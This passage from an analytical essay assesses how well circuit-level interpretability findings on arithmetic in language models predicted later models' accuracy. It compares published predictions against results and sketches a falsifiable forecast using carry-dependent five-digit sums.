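When Nikankin and colleagues removed Pythia's matching neurons, its accuracy collapsed, which is the best evidence against a second mechanism. But this test can reveal only mechanisms that take over immediately and on the same prompts, so it would miss one that the model uses only for longer numbers or another kind of text.

Researchers have found spare mechanisms in other tasks. Yavuz cites work in which backup attention heads took over when researchers removed the main ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes interchangeable pathways in Llama-2 7B, several of which write the answer simultaneously during written reasoning. In Yavuz's own experiments with two-step factual questions, patching 12 neurons usually changed the model's answer. Two non-overlapping groups of these neurons could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for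 another and 7 of 8 for a third. None of these tasks is arithmetic, so the findings show only that spare mechanisms for arithmetic are a realistic possibility.

Even a single mechanism can vary in accuracy. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same 2,520 multiplications, all with answers below 1,000, in three formats.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
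| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The three formats share many of the neurons that matter most. Yet testing the smallest model only on symbols would have suggested a limit of 21%, when the same weights could reach 73%. Code may give those neurons better input, or it may bring in additional components. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work by Mamidanna and others, who found that a small set of attention connections was enough for plain arithmetic but not for code or word problems.

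### Can the circuit extend to harder problems?

Some circuits clearly have a limited range. The four-digit multiplication network that Bai and colleagues traced relies on attention to particular positions, and the one-layer adder fails on long chains of carries. Nikankin and colleagues argue that in language models "no heuristic is likely to generalize to all possible results".

That is true of any single rule, but training can add rules to a bag or improve the balance between them. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in all four models they studied, even though the models differed greatly in accuracy.

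| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% |

Learning that a model uses a bag of heuristics therefore tells us very little about its accuracy, even on numbers of the size studied.

Rules about results below 1,000 do not directly apply to an eight-digit product. But the model writes that product one token at a time, so it could reuse some of its rules at every step. It would also need a way to work out the partial products and carries. Nobody seems to have tested whether the heuristic neurons in a large language model can help with this, so the premise is supported for some small networks but untested for large language models.

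### Will later models work the same way?

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provides the best support for this premise. It followed a circuit for a language task through training and across model sizes. The task was to work out which of two named people a sentence should mention next. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The paper concludes that circuits in small models can be informative about larger ones. In arithmetic, the periodic number code that Fu and colleagues studied also appears in models ranging from small to very large.

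A shared number code does not fix accuracy, however, since nobody would expect the smallest GPT-2 to multiply as well as DeepSeek-V3.

The way models use their components can also change. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues found a clear division of labour, in which attention brings in the operands and MLP layers combine them. They did not find it in GPT-2 XL, which could not do simple sums. A forecast based on GPT-2 XL's circuit would have missed the arrangement that made the larger model succeed. It would also have been wrong about GPT-2 XL. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned that model on short additions, it got over 99% of them right.

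In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only for two-digit numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an intervention that works in one model may not work in another. Until someone traces multiplication in the most accurate models, we won't know whether those models still use the circuits that people based their forecasts on.

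### Does written working get round the limit?

This premise fails most clearly when a model writes out its working, because it can then break a long product into steps that a circuit for small numbers can do. The limit then depends on how reliably the model carries out many steps in a row, which a study of correct single-token answers does not measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost certainly worked at length, made no mistakes when multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers.

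### How the predictions fared

Each prediction in the table is judged under its own conditions. For example, a model's success when it writes out its working does not count against a claim about direct answers.

| Prediction | Answer condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: language models never learn a general multiplication algorithm | Without tools | Open | Accuracy still falls with length, but an unreliable algorithm would also produce that pattern |
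| Nikankin and colleagues: better mathematics may need fundamental changes | Direct, one token | Too vague | It names no accuracy, number length or test of what is fundamental |
| Baeumel and colleagues' lookahead: models guess a carry when the next column adds up to 9 | Direct | Largely borne out in the three models studied, contradicted as an upper limit | Errors occurred in the predicted places, but Gemma did better than the limit allows |
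| Mims: performance may be levelling off | Not specified | Contradicted for short products | GPT-5.5 multiplies far better than GPT-5.2 |
| Zhang: no reliable exact arithmetic at any scale | Without tools or written working | Contradicted for four-digit products | Several models get over 90% right |
| Bai and colleagues: more layers do not rescue standard training | Direct | Open | Nobody seems to have trained a much larger network on the same data in the same way |
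| University of Chicago article: leading models fail at four-digit products | Not specified | Contradicted | Leading models succeed even when they answer directly |
| Bie and colleagues: scaling alone is unlikely to fix long addition | Answer only, without code | Open | There is no comparable test of larger successors |
| Amiri and colleagues: removing written steps will stop working as problems grow | Direct | Open | They give no length at which it should fail |

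Zhang's argument that training fills the MLP layers with memorised patterns, whatever the model's size, gives no reason to expect near-perfect accuracy at four digits and failure at five. That would still be true even if Zhang replied that 98.5% is not reliable, or that the best models still fail on five-digit products when they answer directly.

Bie and colleagues concluded that current architectures, data and training practices are "not sufficient for learning to accurately perform basic addition", because most of the models they tested already made mistakes on 20-digit sums. That was true of those models if "accurately" means almost without error at such lengths. But those mistakes do not show whether the architecture, the data or the training is to blame, and better data alone might be enough. The prediction about scaling will also be hard to settle, because developers rarely make a model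 larger without changing its training.

### What counts as a fundamental change?

The circuit researchers were more cautious than some of their readers. Nikankin and colleagues hedged their prediction and described only four models, and Bai and colleagues expected someone to find a general remedy. The boldest claims, about models of any size, appeared in a theoretical argument and a press article.

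Training also changed, as Nikankin and colleagues had said it might need to. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and probably more arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues doubted the alternative, activation steering, and nobody has reported reaching GPT-5.5's accuracy that way. Du and colleagues' corrections worked only because they supplied the right digit. On this reading, the prediction was correct, and models improved because developers trained new ones differently.

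Almost any outcome would fit the prediction. Every new generation of models comes with new data, new training methods and some changes in design, so whenever models improve, a defender of the prediction can call one of these changes fundamental. If models had not improved, the defender could have said that the necessary changes had not been made yet.

Probability theory gives a simple way to express this objection. An observation $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ only to the extent that the ratio

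$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

is greater than 1. Here $H$ is the claim that better arithmetic requires fundamental changes, and $E$ is the fact that newer models, trained in new ways, multiply better. That fact is about as likely if $H$ is false, since developers would have changed their training anyway. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the improvement is hardly any evidence either way. Only the doubt about steering has clear content, because someone could refute it by making a finished model reliable without giving it the answers.

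Nikankin and colleagues also extended their conclusion from short sums to "mathematical abilities". But in September 2026, as Scientific American reported, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down. The proof was certified with the proof checker Lean. The bag of heuristics in Llama 3 was a poor guide to what later systems could do in mathematics, whatever circuits the OpenAI model uses for sums.

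### Circuits or trend lines?

Forecasters can ignore the mechanism and extrapolate from past scores. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for answers given without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. For direct answers, it has doubled about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning found that it doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

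PulseAugur's *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, a short summary of research on the same trend, puts GPT-5.5's horizon at just over 3 minutes and projects 25 minutes by 2030, about three more doublings.

Anyone who followed this trend would have correctly expected direct answers to keep improving, which Zhang and the press article got wrong. But the trend does not predict how many digits a model can multiply, because the time people take is a poor measure of what a network can do in a fixed number of layers. Most people need minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, and much less time to work out a nested expression such as ((1 + 3) – (15 % 7)) × 2. Qwen3.5 gets nearly all of the long products right, but fewer than a fifth of the nested expressions.

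Broader indexes are even less informative about arithmetic. The combined mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock competition exams and results from MathArena. A model could score higher on such an index by reasoning better in writing, even if its ability to multiply without written steps stayed the same.

Trends in multiplication scores would be more relevant, but no smooth curve would have predicted both the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and the lack of any gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

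Trend lines have the better record on whether models will improve, but they do not identify which sums a particular model will get wrong. The lookahead hypothesis correctly predicted which carries Llama 3 would have trouble with.

### A forecast that could fail

A useful forecast from a circuit would make that kind of prediction and set all the conditions in advance. Take the sum that the one-layer adder got wrong, 77778 + 22222 = 100,000. Suppose researchers patch a language model that uses single-digit tokens and find that it can use only the three leftmost columns when it writes the first digit of such a sum. Here each of those columns adds up to 9, so the first digit depends on a carry from further right, which the model cannot detect.

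Changing one tens digit gives 77768 + 22222 = 99,990. The three leftmost columns are the same as before, so the model should start both answers with the same digit. The correct first digits differ, so it can get at most one of the answers right. Changing a hundreds digit instead gives 77678 + 22222 = 99,900. The third column then adds up to 8, which rules out a carry into the columns to its left, so the model should start the answer correctly.

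The noisy quantisation model, in which carries come from an imprecise estimate, gives a different prediction. All three totals are within 0.1% of 100,000, so a language model with the noise level that Wen and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B should get the first digit wrong about half the time in every case.

| Sum | Correct first digit | Expected accuracy if the model uses three columns | Expected accuracy with a noisy estimate |
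|---|---|---|---|
| 77778 + 22222 and 77768 + 22222 | 1 and 9 | At most 50% across the two | About 50% |
| 77678 + 22222 | 9 | Nearly 100% | About 51% |

To turn this into a forecast, the researchers would publish several hundred sums of each kind before testing the model on them. They would name the exact model version, require a direct answer without tools, and fix the prompt, including the number of solved examples. That number greatly affected Qwen3.5's performance in tests by Baherwani and colleagues. The researchers would also set a threshold for refuting the three-column limit, such as more than 55% correct first digits on the paired sums.

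An ordinary benchmark would probably miss such a limit. In random sums of two five-digit numbers, the three leftmost columns each add up to 9 in only about 1 in 1,000 problems, so the model could get a near-perfect score while guessing on all of these sums.

To extend the forecast to a later model, the researchers would have to say which changes they expect to leave the limit in place, such as doubling the model's size with the same training data. They could then patch the new model before giving it the sums. If they still found the three-column limit but the model got 90% of the paired sums right, their account of the circuit would be wrong. If they no longer found the limit, the circuit would have changed, and their mistake would be assuming that later models keep it.
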